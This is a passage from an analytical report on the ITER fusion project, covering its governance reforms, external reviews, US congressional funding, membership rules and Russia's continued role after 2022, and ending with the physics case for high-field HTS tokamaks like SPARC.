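- The Reserve Fund for design changes was worth "several percent" of the cost of the components. Earlier directors-general controlled very little money of this kind and needed the Council's approval to draw on other reserves.
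- Bigot could choose senior managers regardless of nationality. Only his two deputies needed the Council's approval, although the Agreement gives the Council the appointment of all senior staff.

Bigot also set up joint project teams and aimed to freeze the design of critical components by the end of 2015, so that factories would stop receiving changes. The freeze only partly succeeded. In April 2016 the final design was still only 89 per cent complete, and the in-vessel coils were being redesigned.

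The Council had given Bigot authority to make "any technical decision" he considered in the project's interest. This was formally a big change, but he still could not command an agency. Iotti (2015), in *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, wrote that any agency could effectively block a director-general's decision and that the project was "a loose collaboration of competing interests". He called Bigot's changes drastic but noted that they stayed within the Agreement. The agencies kept their veto, but the project board forced them to use it openly and sent disputes to the Council with a deadline.

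### The review of the 2016 plan

In November 2015 Bigot proposed a new schedule, and the Council asked an outside group to check whether it was credible. Albrecht Wagner, a former head of the German accelerator laboratory DESY, chaired the 14-person group. ITER's members nominated the experts, according to Campbell (2016).

The group praised Bigot's leadership and found "substantial improvement in project performance", but it also found that trust between the ITER Organization and the agencies was "still not deep" and recommended changes to the personnel department. *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost* (Clery, 2016) reported that the group judged the 2025 date technically feasible but thought the extra 4.6 billion euros was more than the members could be expected to provide. The group also warned about the schedule's lack of contingency.

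The Council's account was much more positive. ITER Organization's *ITER Council Review Group provides external validation of project progress* (2016) quotes the group's praise but omits its warning about contingency. That June, according to ITER, the Council declared the updated schedule "duly validated" by the group. But the governments received the full report, so they knew about the warning when they endorsed the date.

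The division of power had little to do with this failure. The reviewers found the weakness in the plan four years before the project admitted it would miss the date. The Council could have insisted on a contingency, but that would have meant a later date or more money, and the members were already struggling to pay for the plan they had.

### What went wrong again by 2022

The faulty vessel sectors and thermal shields came to light under the management that was supposed to have fixed the project. Michel Claessens, ITER's former head of communications, was that management's harshest critic. In *ITER: A Whistleblower Report* (2021, revised March 2022), he alleged that Bigot ran the organization through an unofficial team outside the management structure, that staff were afraid to speak, and that managers manipulated data to make delays look smaller. He also wrote that the ITER Organization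 had planned to install two damaged vessel sectors to avoid missing a milestone.

Bigot had dismissed Claessens 23 days after taking office, so Claessens was hardly neutral, and much of his evidence came from conversations with unnamed colleagues. His cost estimate of 41 billion euros is well above what Europe's budget implies. But other evidence supports parts of his account. The International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled in 2018 in favour of a head of personnel whom ITER had dismissed. Crews did lower a module with a faulty sector into the pit in May 2022. And Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general that year after Bigot's death, later spoke of changing the culture so that people would not hide problems, according to World Nuclear News. A new director-general has reasons to criticise the previous management, but Barabaschi had led the European agency from March 2015 and knew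 the project well.

Critics accused both Motojima and Bigot of relying on an inner circle outside the formal structure. A director-general cannot command the seven agencies, and the members divide the staff posts among themselves, so he may well prefer to work through people he trusts. But bad news then has fewer ways to reach him. The 2013 assessors had found the leadership too weak to make decisions. Decisions came faster under Bigot, but a firm public deadline gave managers a reason to play down defects.

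### Barabaschi's changes

Barabaschi started a reform programme in 2022 to simplify project management, improve reporting and pay more attention to quality control, according to Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024). He lists a major reorganisation, new assembly contracts in 2023, better control of design changes, and renewed trust with the French nuclear regulator.

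The most important decision was to stop assembly and repair the faulty parts, which meant the project missed a visible milestone. Reporting had been slow even on these faults. Nuclear News says the project identified them in late 2022, but the regulator had written to the director-general about the vessel sectors in January 2022.

None of the changes on Barabaschi's list needed an amendment to the Agreement. A director-general can already reorganise his staff with the Council's approval, change the contracts for work on the site and repair what the members have delivered. The agencies still belong to the members, and the total budget still requires unanimity.

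### Who checked the 2024 plan, and who audits the project

For the 2024 plan, each member nominated five experts, 35 in all, in late 2023. They met ITER staff at a workshop in France and found the main elements of the outline research plan "appropriate", but asked for more work on some points. After a second workshop, the plan was due to go to the Council's Science and Technology Advisory Committee in May 2024 and to the Council in June. The Council then called for further evaluation of the cost and schedule.

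The experts' published conclusions concern the research plan, whereas Wagner's group had also examined money, staff and construction dates. ITER's members nominated the reviewers both times. This gives governments confidence in the result, but the reviewers owe their appointment to the same governments that will pay for the plan.

European institutions have mostly examined the European agency, Fusion for Energy. In 2013 a report that the European Parliament commissioned from Ernst & Young called the agency's decision-making "cumbersome" and said the agency had been unfit to operate when it became independent in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013). In 2015 Parliament's budgetary control committee criticised the central organization as well, for late payments and rising costs, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

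The European Court of Auditors audits the European agency's annual accounts by testing transactions and checking financial controls. A separate Financial Audit Board, with one auditor from each member, audits the ITER Organization's accounts. Neither mandate covers all seven members' agencies, so both sets of accounts can pass audit without the auditors learning what the whole machine costs.

### Was governance the root fault?

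If governance was the main cause of ITER's problems, performance should have improved when governance did. The planned start of deuterium-tritium operation offers a rough test. It slipped by eight years between the 2010 and 2016 baselines, and by four years between the 2016 and 2024 baselines. The project was therefore losing time at less than half the earlier rate after Bigot's reforms, despite the pandemic. Since the start of 2024, under Barabaschi, it has kept slightly ahead of its schedule.

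This fits the claim, but the 2010 date was unusually optimistic, so much of the first delay would have occurred under any management. The work also moved from design to manufacturing and then to assembly, where progress is easier to predict.

Governance explains ITER's delays better than its cost. Bigot's article in Nature, *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, used the vacuum vessel as an example of divided authority, describing almost endless negotiation among the ITER Organization, the members and their suppliers that had already cost tens of millions of euros. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 9 billion euros by which the cost estimate had risen by 2010. Delays caused by slow decisions cost more, though nobody has separated them from other delays.

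Iotti did not think the model was wrong. He said such a project needs to start with a complete design, strong systems engineering, an experienced organisation, a cost estimate backed by industry, and someone in charge. ITER lacked many of these. As chair of the Council, he had reason to defend the Agreement, but the history supports him on the design and the estimate, which were both inadequate before the Council existed. Having no one in charge made those problems slower and more expensive to correct.

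### The next unanimous decision

The members will soon have to use the Agreement's hardest rule again. The Agreement entered into force in October 2007 for 35 years, so it expires in October 2042, and it reserves the last five years for shutting the machine down unless France accepts a shorter period. Under the original terms, a five-year shutdown would begin in October 2037, but the current schedule starts deuterium-tritium operation in 2039 and reaches a plasma gain of ten in 2044.

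The Council can extend the Agreement by up to ten years, but only if it decides unanimously at least six years before the Agreement expires, by October 2036. A special committee must start considering an extension by October 2034, the year in which research is due to begin. The members will therefore have at most about two years of results when they decide, and possibly none if the start slips again. A full extension would run to 2052. If the last five years still went to the shutdown, operators would have about three years after 2044 to improve on a gain of ten. Any longer programme would require an amendment that all seven members ratify.

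## American funding: Congress and the Energy Department

The president's officials negotiated and signed the 35-year ITER Agreement, but Congress funds the American share one fiscal year (October to September) at a time, through appropriations laws. Congress can also authorise a programme, which makes it legal but does not pay for it. ITER's money comes from the fusion budget of the Energy Department's Office of Science, so the project competes for funds with American fusion experiments and with large projects in other fields.

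### The exit of the 1990s and the return

The United States did not renew the design agreement when it ended in 1998. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), which dates the exit to 1999, reports that Congress thought the machine too large and expensive and doubted its technical basis. The technical doubts came soon after the Texas physicists forecast poor confinement, although the official American review of 1997 had still endorsed the machine as an experiment. GAO adds that the other partners shrank the machine in response to the American exit. But none of them had been ready to pay for the 1998 design either.

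President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 authorised his officials to negotiate an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act set several conditions. The agreement had to:

- define the American contribution to construction and operation clearly;
- give American companies a share of the high-technology components at least in proportion to that contribution;
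- protect the United States from cost overruns in components made elsewhere;
- give American researchers all the data and a fair share of the experiments.

In-kind procurement suited the second and third conditions well. The first was harder to meet because the Agreement set the American contribution as a share of the cost rather than a fixed sum. The Department was using a preliminary estimate of $1.12 billion. On 26 October 2007, two days after the Agreement came into force, GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2007) called for a definitive estimate.

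The United States is only partly protected against cost overruns. It does not pay when a Korean factory's prices rise, but it pays its share of any growth in the ITER Organization's budget. It also has to keep its own project staff employed for longer when another member is late.

### The fiscal 2008 law

For fiscal 2008, the Bush administration requested 160 million dollars to start buying ITER components. The House and Senate bills both included the full amount, as fusion scientists noted in a protest letter published by the American Institute of Physics. Then a budget dispute between the White House and congressional Democrats forced late cuts across the physical sciences. Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown* (2008) reports that particle physics suffered most, with hundreds of job cuts planned at two large laboratories.

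The final law, which Bush signed two months after the ITER Agreement took effect, provided "$0 for the U.S. contribution to ITER" and $10.7 million for supporting research. It also forbade the Department to make up the difference with money from other fusion work, AIP reported. Domestic fusion research received $278.5 million, slightly more than the $268 million the administration had requested, according to Fusion Power Associates' *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding* (2007).

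The American Physical Society (2007) said that Congress had "critically" damaged American credibility as a scientific partner. In January Raymond Orbach, the Department's under secretary for science, wrote to ITER's director-general that the United States was "firmly committed to meeting our obligations" (Fusion Power Associates, 2008), but he had almost no money to meet them.

The timing limited the practical damage, because the 2007 design review had found so many necessary changes that the ITER Organization could not yet tell the Americans exactly what to build. Some money also arrived later. GAO records $26 million for ITER in fiscal 2008 and $124 million in 2009.

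### A total that nobody would commit to

Congress might have paid more willingly if it had known the full price. In 2010 the Department's science office obtained an exemption from rules requiring a firm cost and schedule for the American work. According to Fusion Power Associates (2014), the Department refused for years to release its changing estimates, until Ned Sauthoff, head of the American project office, showed them to an advisory committee in April 2014.

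Sauthoff's figures show how the plan changed. In April 2011, the project office wanted its annual funding to rise from $80 million to $350 million and expected a total of $2.5 billion. By November, it had lowered the peak to $300 million and raised the total to $2.6 billion. In 2013, the Department promised to keep the total to $2.4 billion and planned a flat $225 million a year so that ITER would not take too much money from domestic research. At that rate, the project office calculated a total of $3.9 billion and completion in 2033, compared with an original estimate of 2013.

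Science's *After Election 2014* (2014) describes how the exemption and the open-ended spending annoyed Dianne Feinstein and Lamar Alexander, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's energy spending subcommittee. They and other senators asked GAO to investigate. GAO traced the increase since 2008 mainly to these changes:

- better knowledge of what the American components would cost, 770 million dollars;
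- more contingency, 681 million;
- delays, 544 million;
- higher cash payments to the ITER Organization, 348 million.

GAO found the estimate mostly sound, but noted that the project office had not tested how the total would change if the most expensive component, the cooling water system, cost more than expected. An internal review had already concluded that the total was more likely to fall between 4 and 6.5 billion dollars. In December 2023, the Department finally set a baseline for all the American work, at 6.5 billion in 2023 dollars. The review's range was in a different year's dollars, but it was closer to the baseline than the project office's estimate.

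The flat funding was a cause of delay. Six of the ten experts GAO interviewed wanted the money to rise and then fall with the work, and some thought this would save hundreds of millions of dollars. Department officials agreed that it would save money, but they had chosen the flat plan to spare other programmes. A later comparison suggests that delay added little to the cost. In 2016 the Department put the American total at 4.65 billion dollars if first plasma came in 2025 and 4.76 billion if it came in 2028, an increase of about 2 per cent for three more years.

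### The Senate's attempts to leave

Feinstein tried to end American involvement in ITER through the fiscal 2015 spending bill, AIP reported. She failed, and ITER got about the $150 million that the Department had requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee called for withdrawal again in 2017, according to AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER*, while the House continued to include money for ITER in its bills.

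The compromises kept the United States in ITER but did not fund its work on time. For fiscal 2017, the Department asked for 125 million dollars, according to the Potomac Institute's *Department of Energy Recommends Continuation of ITER*. The House prevailed over the Senate that year, and ITER received 50 million.

Alexander objected mainly that ITER would take money from projects that he and the Department considered more important, including faster supercomputers and better X-ray and neutron sources. One of these projects, a new target station for a neutron source, was at Oak Ridge in his own state of Tennessee, where the American ITER office is also based.

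### The reviews of 2016 and 2018

Congress ordered the energy secretary to recommend by 2 May 2016 whether the United States should stay in ITER. The secretary, Ernest Moniz, answered later that month in the Department of Energy's *Report on the U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* (2016). He advised staying through fiscal 2018, concentrating on the work needed for first plasma, and then reconsidering. His support depended on continued progress, more openness about risks, and management reforms that he expected the ITER Council to accept.

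The Department told Congress that the new schedule's date for first plasma, 2025, was "not realistically achievable" and that 2028 was more likely (Ambrose 2016, *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER, Warns of Potential Delays to Other Projects*). A month later the ITER Council, on which the Department represents the United States, endorsed the 2025 date. The Department's estimate of 2028 also turned out to be much too early.

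The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, conducted the second review. In December 2017 they warned in an interim report that leaving ITER could isolate American scientists and force them to find a new domestic way to study burning plasmas, according to Fusion Power Associates' *National Academies Releases Fusion Study Interim Report* (2017). In their final report a year later, they recommended staying because no other route to a burning plasma of power-plant size offered better value for money. They also recommended a national programme leading to a compact pilot plant that would produce electricity at the lowest possible capital cost, according to their *To Benefit From its Investments in Fusion Energy, U.S. Should Remain in ITER* (2018). Following both recommendations would require Congress to spend more than following either one alone.

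By then, Congress had already raised ITER's fiscal 2018 funding to $122 million from a planned $63 million, according to Digital Journal.

### Steadier money since 2018

The table shows ITER's funding in millions of dollars unless noted. The figures in 2023 dollars come from the Congressional Research Service. The last two rows cover the whole Office of Science, and ITER receives a small part of that office's funding.

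| Fiscal year | Requested or planned | Appropriated | In 2023 dollars | Estimated total American cost at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | 60 | 90 | 1.1 billion |
| 2008 | 160 | 10.7, later 26 | 37 | 1.45–2.2 billion |
| 2011 | – | 80 | 109 | 2.5 billion |
| 2014 | 225 | 200 | 255 | 3.9 billion, or 4–6.5 billion in the internal review |
| 2017 | 125 | 50 | 62 | 4.65–4.76 billion |
| 2018 | 63 | 122 | 146 | – |
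| 2024 | – | 240 | 240 | 6.5 billion |
| 2026 | – | 8.4 billion (whole office) | – | – |
| 2027 | about 6.7 billion (whole office) | 8.5 billion in the House bill (whole office) | – | – |

In real terms, American funding for ITER peaked at 280 million dollars in fiscal 2020 and then declined slowly to 240 million in 2024. In December 2020 Congress passed an Energy Act that explicitly authorised American participation in ITER's construction and operation. The spending committees had already begun providing larger sums a year earlier.

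The recent disputes have been about science budgets in general. *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (Eos, 2026) reports that Congress largely rejected the deep cuts President Trump proposed for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, his administration again asked for much less for the Office of Science, about a fifth below its 2026 level. The proposed cut for fusion was relatively mild. *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026) puts it at about 40 million dollars, which is about 5 per cent of the 2024 fusion budget.

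In May 2026 the House committee voted down an amendment that would have cut the office's funding to the president's figure, according to the American Public Power Association. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill on 12 November. Chuck Fleischmann, the Tennessee Republican who leads the House subcommittee, expected Congress to pass a final version before 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

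### Late money and late components

As of 2017, the United States had not come close to paying its 9 per cent share in any year since rejoining ITER, according to Physics Today's *Scientific panel urges US to stay in ITER*. Officials told GAO that the flat funding plan left gaps between designing some systems and making them, and that some American components would probably be late. The $150 million requested for 2015 covered that year's commitments but was not enough to meet the milestones in ITER's official schedule.

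The 2013 estimate also assumed only limited cash payments to the ITER Organization from 2014 to 2016. The organization uses this cash to pay for its central staff and for assembly in France, so it bears the shortfall. Most of the money for hardware is spent in the United States. By the end of 2023, the American project had awarded more than $900 million to industry and more than $500 million to national laboratories. Its contracts and grants reached 46 states, so many members of Congress have a local reason to keep funding it.

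Late American funding has probably not delayed any major ITER milestone so far, because other work was always further behind. By 2014 site preparation was 30 months behind schedule, and in 2022 assembly stopped because of faulty vessel sectors and thermal shields, none of which came from the United States. The United States finished its solenoid modules in 2025, before repairs to the machine's other parts were complete.

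This protection is disappearing as ITER catches up. The United States had delivered 60 per cent of its hardware by May 2024. The cooling water system is due in fiscal 2029, the system that processes the exhaust gases in 2030, the fuel pellet injector in 2032, and the lines that carry radio waves to the plasma in 2033. Research is due to begin in 2034, so a funding shortfall like those of 2008 and 2017 could now delay the whole machine.

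The current level of funding looks roughly sufficient. The United States had contributed $2.9 billion by the end of 2023, in 2023 dollars, which leaves $3.6 billion of the expected total. Spread evenly until 2040, when US construction payments end, this comes to about $210 million a year. But the hardware should be complete by the end of 2035, so the need is greater in the next few years.

### Did ITER starve American fusion research?

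ITER's share of the American fusion budget peaked at 40 per cent in fiscal 2014 and came close to that again in the early 2020s. Congressional Research Service totals, minus ITER, show that the rest of the programme received between $378 million and $412 million a year in 2023 dollars from 2007 to 2017, except in 2013, when it fell to $331 million while ITER's funding rose. Since 2018 it has received between $471 million and $550 million a year.

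As critics say, ITER absorbed nearly all the growth in the US fusion budget. Of the 177 million dollars added in real terms between 2007 and 2014, 165 million went to ITER. For a decade, American laboratories had no more to spend on their own experiments than when the ITER Agreement was signed.

The fusion laboratories would not necessarily have received ITER's money if the United States had left. In fiscal 2008 Congress gave ITER $149 million less than the administration had requested, and the domestic programme only $10.5 million more. In 2023 dollars, it cut ITER's funding by $80 million in 2011, when the rest of the fusion programme lost $6 million, and by $85 million in 2017, when the rest gained nothing. The savings went to other parts of the budget or were not spent. Alexander's complaint was therefore stronger than the laboratories', because his preferred projects were elsewhere in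 the Office of Science, although annual totals are not enough to identify which of them ITER delayed.

### The price of the results and the price of leaving

The United States has full access to ITER's data, but at a higher price than supporters suggest when they say, as they often do, that it gets all the results for 9 per cent of the cost. If construction costs about 30 billion euros, a 9 per cent share is roughly 3 billion dollars, less than half of the 6.5 billion that the Energy Department expects to spend. The difference is partly contingency and partly the high price of American manufacturing.

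Even at 6.5 billion dollars, the United States would pay about a fifth of the machine's total cost. The National Academies argued that this is cheaper than building an equivalent machine alone, and that argument still holds, though private compact tokamaks may offer another way to study some of the same physics.

The United States' obligations were the strongest reason for staying in 2016. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, and the Department warned that withdrawal could cost more than 2 billion dollars. The United States had then spent about 1 billion of an expected 4.7 billion, so leaving would have saved at most about 1.7 billion over nearly two decades. It would also have lost its place in the experiment just before the machine's assembly. Refusing to pay would have saved more, but the Department expected other countries to see the United States as an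 unreliable partner in future projects if it did.

How much credibility the United States lost is harder to judge. The warnings came mostly from physicists and officials who wanted the funding to continue, and the other members kept working with the Americans after 2008. But they could not plan around an American contribution that rose or fell by half from one year to the next.

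## Membership and its political shocks

The ITER Agreement makes withdrawal slow and expensive, but it could not force the US Congress to pay on time. It also has no mechanism for expelling a member, which became important when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### Rules for joining and leaving

The table gives the main rules in the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*.

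| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Joining as a full member | Any state or international organisation may apply. The Council must agree unanimously and sets the conditions. |
| Cooperating without joining | The Council must approve each agreement unanimously. |
| Leaving | Any member except Europe, the host, may give notice once the Agreement has been in force for ten years, which it had been by October 2017. |
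| Debts of a member that leaves | Its share of the construction cost, and also its share of the decommissioning cost if it leaves during operation |
| Expelling or suspending a member | No provision |
| Ending the Agreement early | All seven members must agree. |

Notice of withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a member stays for one to two years after giving it. When the United States debated withdrawing in 2016, the Agreement did not yet allow it. Licences to use technology developed for ITER continue after a member leaves.

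The ITER Agreement sets no penalty for a member that stops paying. The rules on contributions are in the financial regulations, which the Council can change only unanimously, so a member in default could block tougher rules. The outcome of mediation would not bind that member either.

As host, Europe must also provide the land free of charge, bring electricity and cooling water to the site, adapt the roads from the port, and run an international school for staff members' children. When the experiments end, France takes over the radioactive machine and a decommissioning fund that the members build up during operation. The ITER Organization then has no liability unless it and France have agreed otherwise, so France bears the risk that the fund is too small.

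### Canada, Japan and India

Canada, Europe, Japan and Russia began negotiations on building ITER in November 2001. Canada had offered a site but withdrew in December 2003. No agreement existed yet, so Canada owed the others nothing for construction. Canada later signed a cooperation agreement with ITER that gives it no vote.

By the time Canada left, the talks were deadlocked over two other sites, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. The stand-off lasted another eighteen months, until ministers chose Cadarache in Moscow on 28 June 2005. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) lists what Japan received in return:

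- Europe and Japan would each put 339 million euros into joint fusion research in Japan, known as the Broader Approach.
- Japanese suppliers would make part of Europe's contribution, equivalent to about 10 per cent of the construction cost.
- Japan would get more staff posts than its own contribution of about 10 per cent justified.
- Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general.

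At the 2006 estimate of about 5 billion euros, the transferred orders were worth around 500 million, roughly as much as Japan's whole contribution to construction. Europe gave up about 840 million euros in orders and research money to host the machine, on top of paying almost half of its cost.

India joined in December 2005, four months before the negotiators finished the text. Europe had agreed to pay 50 per cent of the cost and each of the five other members 10 per cent, so adding India at 10 per cent brought the total to 110 per cent. The seven members therefore reduced Europe's share to five elevenths and each other member's to one eleventh. They kept the extra tenth as a reserve that the Council could call on by unanimous decision. No country has joined as a full member since.

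### Britain and Switzerland

Britain and Switzerland took part in ITER through Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which legally holds Europe's membership, and were never members in their own right. The Agreement's rules on withdrawal therefore did not apply to them, and their participation depended on their relations with the European Union.

Britain left the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020. A temporary agreement that December allowed some cooperation, according to ITER (2023), but British companies could no longer bid for ITER contracts. British staff could stay, but the Council had to approve each contract renewal. It had approved them up to September 2023, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023), but by then ITER was generally not signing new contracts with British or Swiss citizens and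 companies.

On 7 September 2023 Britain announced that it would rejoin the EU's main research programme but not Euratom's. It would instead spend up to 650 million pounds on its own fusion programme by 2027. The government argued that British industry had been away from ITER for too long to catch up. Nick Walkden of the Fusion Industry Association, which represents private fusion companies, said that many valuable contracts had gone in the meantime. He thought the decision might have been very different if British companies had been able to keep bidding.

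Britain said it remained open to working with ITER, and its atomic energy authority was considering a cooperation agreement like Australia's. Under such an agreement, Britain would have no vote and would have to negotiate access to intellectual property project by project. The Council would have to approve the agreement unanimously, so Russia could veto it.

Switzerland lost its place for reasons unrelated to fusion. The ITER Agreement covers it by name, but as a full associate of Euratom's fusion programme. The EU tied that association to a wider deal on research programmes, and talks on the deal stopped in 2021. Salzarulo (2026), in *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research*, writes that the country had belonged to Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, since 2007 and was out from 2021 to 2025. (ITER dates the earlier membership only from 2014.)

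Switzerland and the EU signed a new agreement on 10 November 2025, and Switzerland rejoined the agency on 1 January 2026 with a seat on its governing board. The Swiss business federation economiesuisse expected the same terms as before 2021. Swiss citizens can again apply for jobs at ITER and Swiss companies can bid for its contracts, according to ITER (2025). Because Switzerland came back through Euratom, it needed a deal with the EU but not a new seat on the ITER Council.

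### Why Russia was not expelled

Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, CERN suspended Russia's observer status, and the European X-ray Free-Electron Laser suspended its agreements with Russian institutions. Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists called for ITER to ban Russia too. But Jan Panek, the European Commission official responsible for ITER, told the European Parliament in March 2022 that the ITER Agreement had no provision for excluding a signatory, Science|Business reported. He thought some kind of sanction was technically possible, but all the members would have to find a compromise, and China and India had not condemned the invasion.

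Three members of the European Parliament raised the matter again in May 2025. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded, according to Leave Russia, a website that tracks foreign organisations' ties with the country.

The members cannot add an expulsion clause without Russia, because all seven must ratify any amendment. The Council also cannot give Russia's components to another member unless Russia consents.

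For ordinary decisions, the voting rules drafted in 2006 gave Europe three votes during construction and every other member one, and required six of the nine votes. Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea, which all imposed sanctions on Russia, together have six. If the Council adopted those rules unchanged, the four could outvote Russia, China and India on matters such as the annual budget, but not on the total budget or the cost shares.

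The Agreement also does not require members to transfer equipment or technology when their own export laws forbid it, so a Western government can impose sanctions that withhold technology from Russia without breaking the Agreement. Russia could use the same clause to withhold its own parts.

### What the war changed

In March 2022 no EU sanctions applied to fusion technology, but the sanctions on trade with Russia made transport harder. Monocle's *The nuclear-fusion project proving that multilateral collaboration still works* reports that extra paperwork and diplomacy caused long delays in shipping components to and from Russia. Barabaschi told the magazine there had been "no change", although he acknowledged some indirect effects. He needs the support of all seven governments, so his claim of "no change" deserves less weight than his acknowledgement of those effects.

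Russia continued its deliveries. Its largest single component, the ring-shaped magnet for the top of the machine, left St Petersburg in November 2022. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that runs Russia's part of the project, calls it the largest superconducting system ever built in the country.

There is less evidence about Russia's financial contributions. In September 2026 Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, said that Russia was still contributing money as well as equipment, according to *«Искусственное Солнце» получит новый модуль с российскими деталями* (2026). He also said that crews would install the sixth sector module by the end of the year, but they had already installed it in July, so he may not have been well briefed. The ITER Organization has not publicly reported any Russian default, and Russia attended the June 2026 Council meeting.

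Russian specialists still work at the site. In June 2026 they finished installing three microwave-heating gyrotron sets that had arrived in 2022, according to Mussa (2026) in *Россия установила ключевые элементы для термоядерного реактора ИТЭР во Франции*.

### What Russia still supplies

Russia is responsible for 25 of ITER's systems. The table gives the state of the main ones in late 2026, mostly from Russian accounts.

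| Russian contribution | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superconductor and one ring magnet | Delivered |
| More than 200 switching devices for the magnets' power supply | Delivered, with commissioning planned from 2027 to 2031 |
| Eight gyrotrons | Three sets installed, four more due within months |
| Four test stands for diagnostic equipment | First arrived in late 2025, second due within months |
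| 40 per cent of the first-wall panels | Still to come |
| All the domes in the middle of the divertor | Still to come |

The switching devices are the most expensive of the 25 systems, and ITER cannot safely run its magnets without them. They interrupt the current in the central solenoid and the ring magnets to start the plasma. If a superconducting coil suddenly becomes resistive, they also draw off its stored energy before it damages the coil.

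On 30 November 2026, RusCable's *АО «НИИЭФА» заключило соглашение с международной организацией ИТЭР о начале работ* (2026) reported that the Efremov Institute, which made the devices, had signed a contract with the ITER Organization to commission them. The first team is due in France in early 2027. Maxim Manzuk, a manager at the institute, said that sanctions had made the negotiations long and difficult. The ITER Organization signed directly with a Rosatom company almost five years into the war, which is good evidence of how both sides see the future.

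Russia's share of the microwave system is shrinking. Its eight gyrotrons were a third of the original 24. The current plan includes more gyrotrons, so Russia's eight will be a sixth of the total at first and eventually a ninth, unless Russia agrees to make more.

### Shared science or irreplaceable parts?

Supporters of ITER tend to credit its survival to a common interest in fusion. Barabaschi told The Economist that people leave their passports behind when they enter the facility, according to Antena 3. A common interest helps explain why Russia stayed. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, says that leaving was never under discussion, according to Юрьева's *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*. Rosatom rebuilt Russia's superconductor industry for ITER and is now building its own tokamak, where experience in France will be useful.

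Russia would also gain little by leaving. In December 2022, TASS reported that Anatoly Krasilnikov, head of Russia's ITER agency, had said a member that withdrew would still have to supply all its promised hardware. The Agreement refers to a member's contribution to the construction cost, not to particular parts, but either way Russia would have to keep contributing to the machine while losing its vote and its place in the experiments.

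Scientific interest explains the Western members' behaviour less well. Physicists at CERN and at the X-ray laser had also worked with Russians for years, yet those organisations cut or reduced their ties. British and Swiss scientists' strong interest in fusion did not keep their countries in ITER once those countries were outside Euratom.

The other explanation is that the members needed Russia's parts. Barabaschi thinks that no member's supply is indispensable, but that finding a replacement can cause delays. This seems right, though the delay would vary greatly between parts. Six members made superconductor for the toroidal field coils, so the others could probably have made Russia's share. Other members also make first-wall panels. The divertor domes come only from Russia, and a new supplier would have to develop and test its own manufacturing process. For the switching devices, another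 company would have to take over more than 200 pieces of equipment that it had not designed.

The other members could not expel Russia because the ITER Agreement did not allow it. But the Western members also accepted Russia's deliveries, admitted its engineers and let the ITER Organization sign a new contract with a Rosatom company. Their need for working hardware explains this cooperation better than scientific fellowship does, although they may also have feared that a dispute with Russia would drive away China or India.

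The Council's records from 2022 could help settle the question. If members asked how long replacing each Russian part would take and then decided against it, the hardware was probably decisive. Orders for duplicates from other suppliers would be even clearer evidence that members wanted to end their dependence. There is no public sign of such inquiries or orders.

If the members stay together because they need Russia's hardware, Western support for Russia's participation should weaken as the parts arrive. Every component of the machine's core was on site by October 2026, according to Channel 24, so Russia's magnet and superconductor no longer give it leverage. Russia will keep some leverage until about 2031 through its unfinished parts and the commissioning work.

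The Council must decide by October 2036 whether to extend the Agreement. By then, the project should need much less from Russian factories. But the Agreement has no provision for extending it for only the other six members, so each Western government will have to decide whether the experiments are worth up to ten more years of partnership with Russia.

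## High-temperature superconducting magnets and the compact tokamak

ITER has to be large because its magnets limit its field. The designers chose niobium-tin, the best superconductor that industry could then supply in quantity. It works up to about 13 tesla at the coils, which leaves only 5 or 6 tesla in the plasma. In *Overview of the SPARC tokamak*, Creely, Greenwald and colleagues (2020) calculate that a machine with ITER's 5.3 tesla needs a major radius of about 6 metres to reach a gain of ten, so ITER is about as small as its magnets allow. High-temperature superconductors (HTS) now offer more than twice the field. In theory, a tokamak that uses them can match ITER's gain with about 2 per cent of ITER's volume.

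### Why the field matters so much

A magnetic field B exerts a pressure of B²/2μ₀, where μ₀ is a physical constant. Physicists compare the plasma's own pressure, p, with this magnetic pressure and call the ratio beta:

β = p / (B²/2μ₀)

Tokamak plasmas become unstable when beta rises above a few per cent, so a stronger field can hold a higher plasma pressure.

The pressure is proportional to density times temperature. Fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the density, because two nuclei have to meet. At the temperatures in a tokamak it also rises roughly with the square of the temperature. It is therefore proportional to p², and replacing p with β × B²/2μ₀ gives

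fusion power per volume ∝ β² × B⁴.

At equal beta, doubling the field produces 16 times as much fusion power in each cubic metre.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, is building an HTS tokamak called SPARC at Devens, Massachusetts. SPARC's field at the plasma centre is 12.2 tesla, compared with ITER's 5.3 tesla. The formula therefore gives SPARC (12.2/5.3)⁴, or about 28, times ITER's fusion power per cubic metre.

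The published projection for SPARC is lower, at about 7 megawatts (MW) per cubic metre, or 12 times ITER's 0.6. The main reason is that SPARC would run at a beta of 1.2 per cent, while ITER's stored energy of 350 megajoules implies about 2.5 per cent. That difference alone would reduce the factor of 28 to between 6 and 7. The projected factor is 12 probably because SPARC's designers assume a sharply peaked plasma, with a centre two and a half times as hot as the average. The low beta has the advantage of keeping the plasma well away from pressure-driven instabilities.

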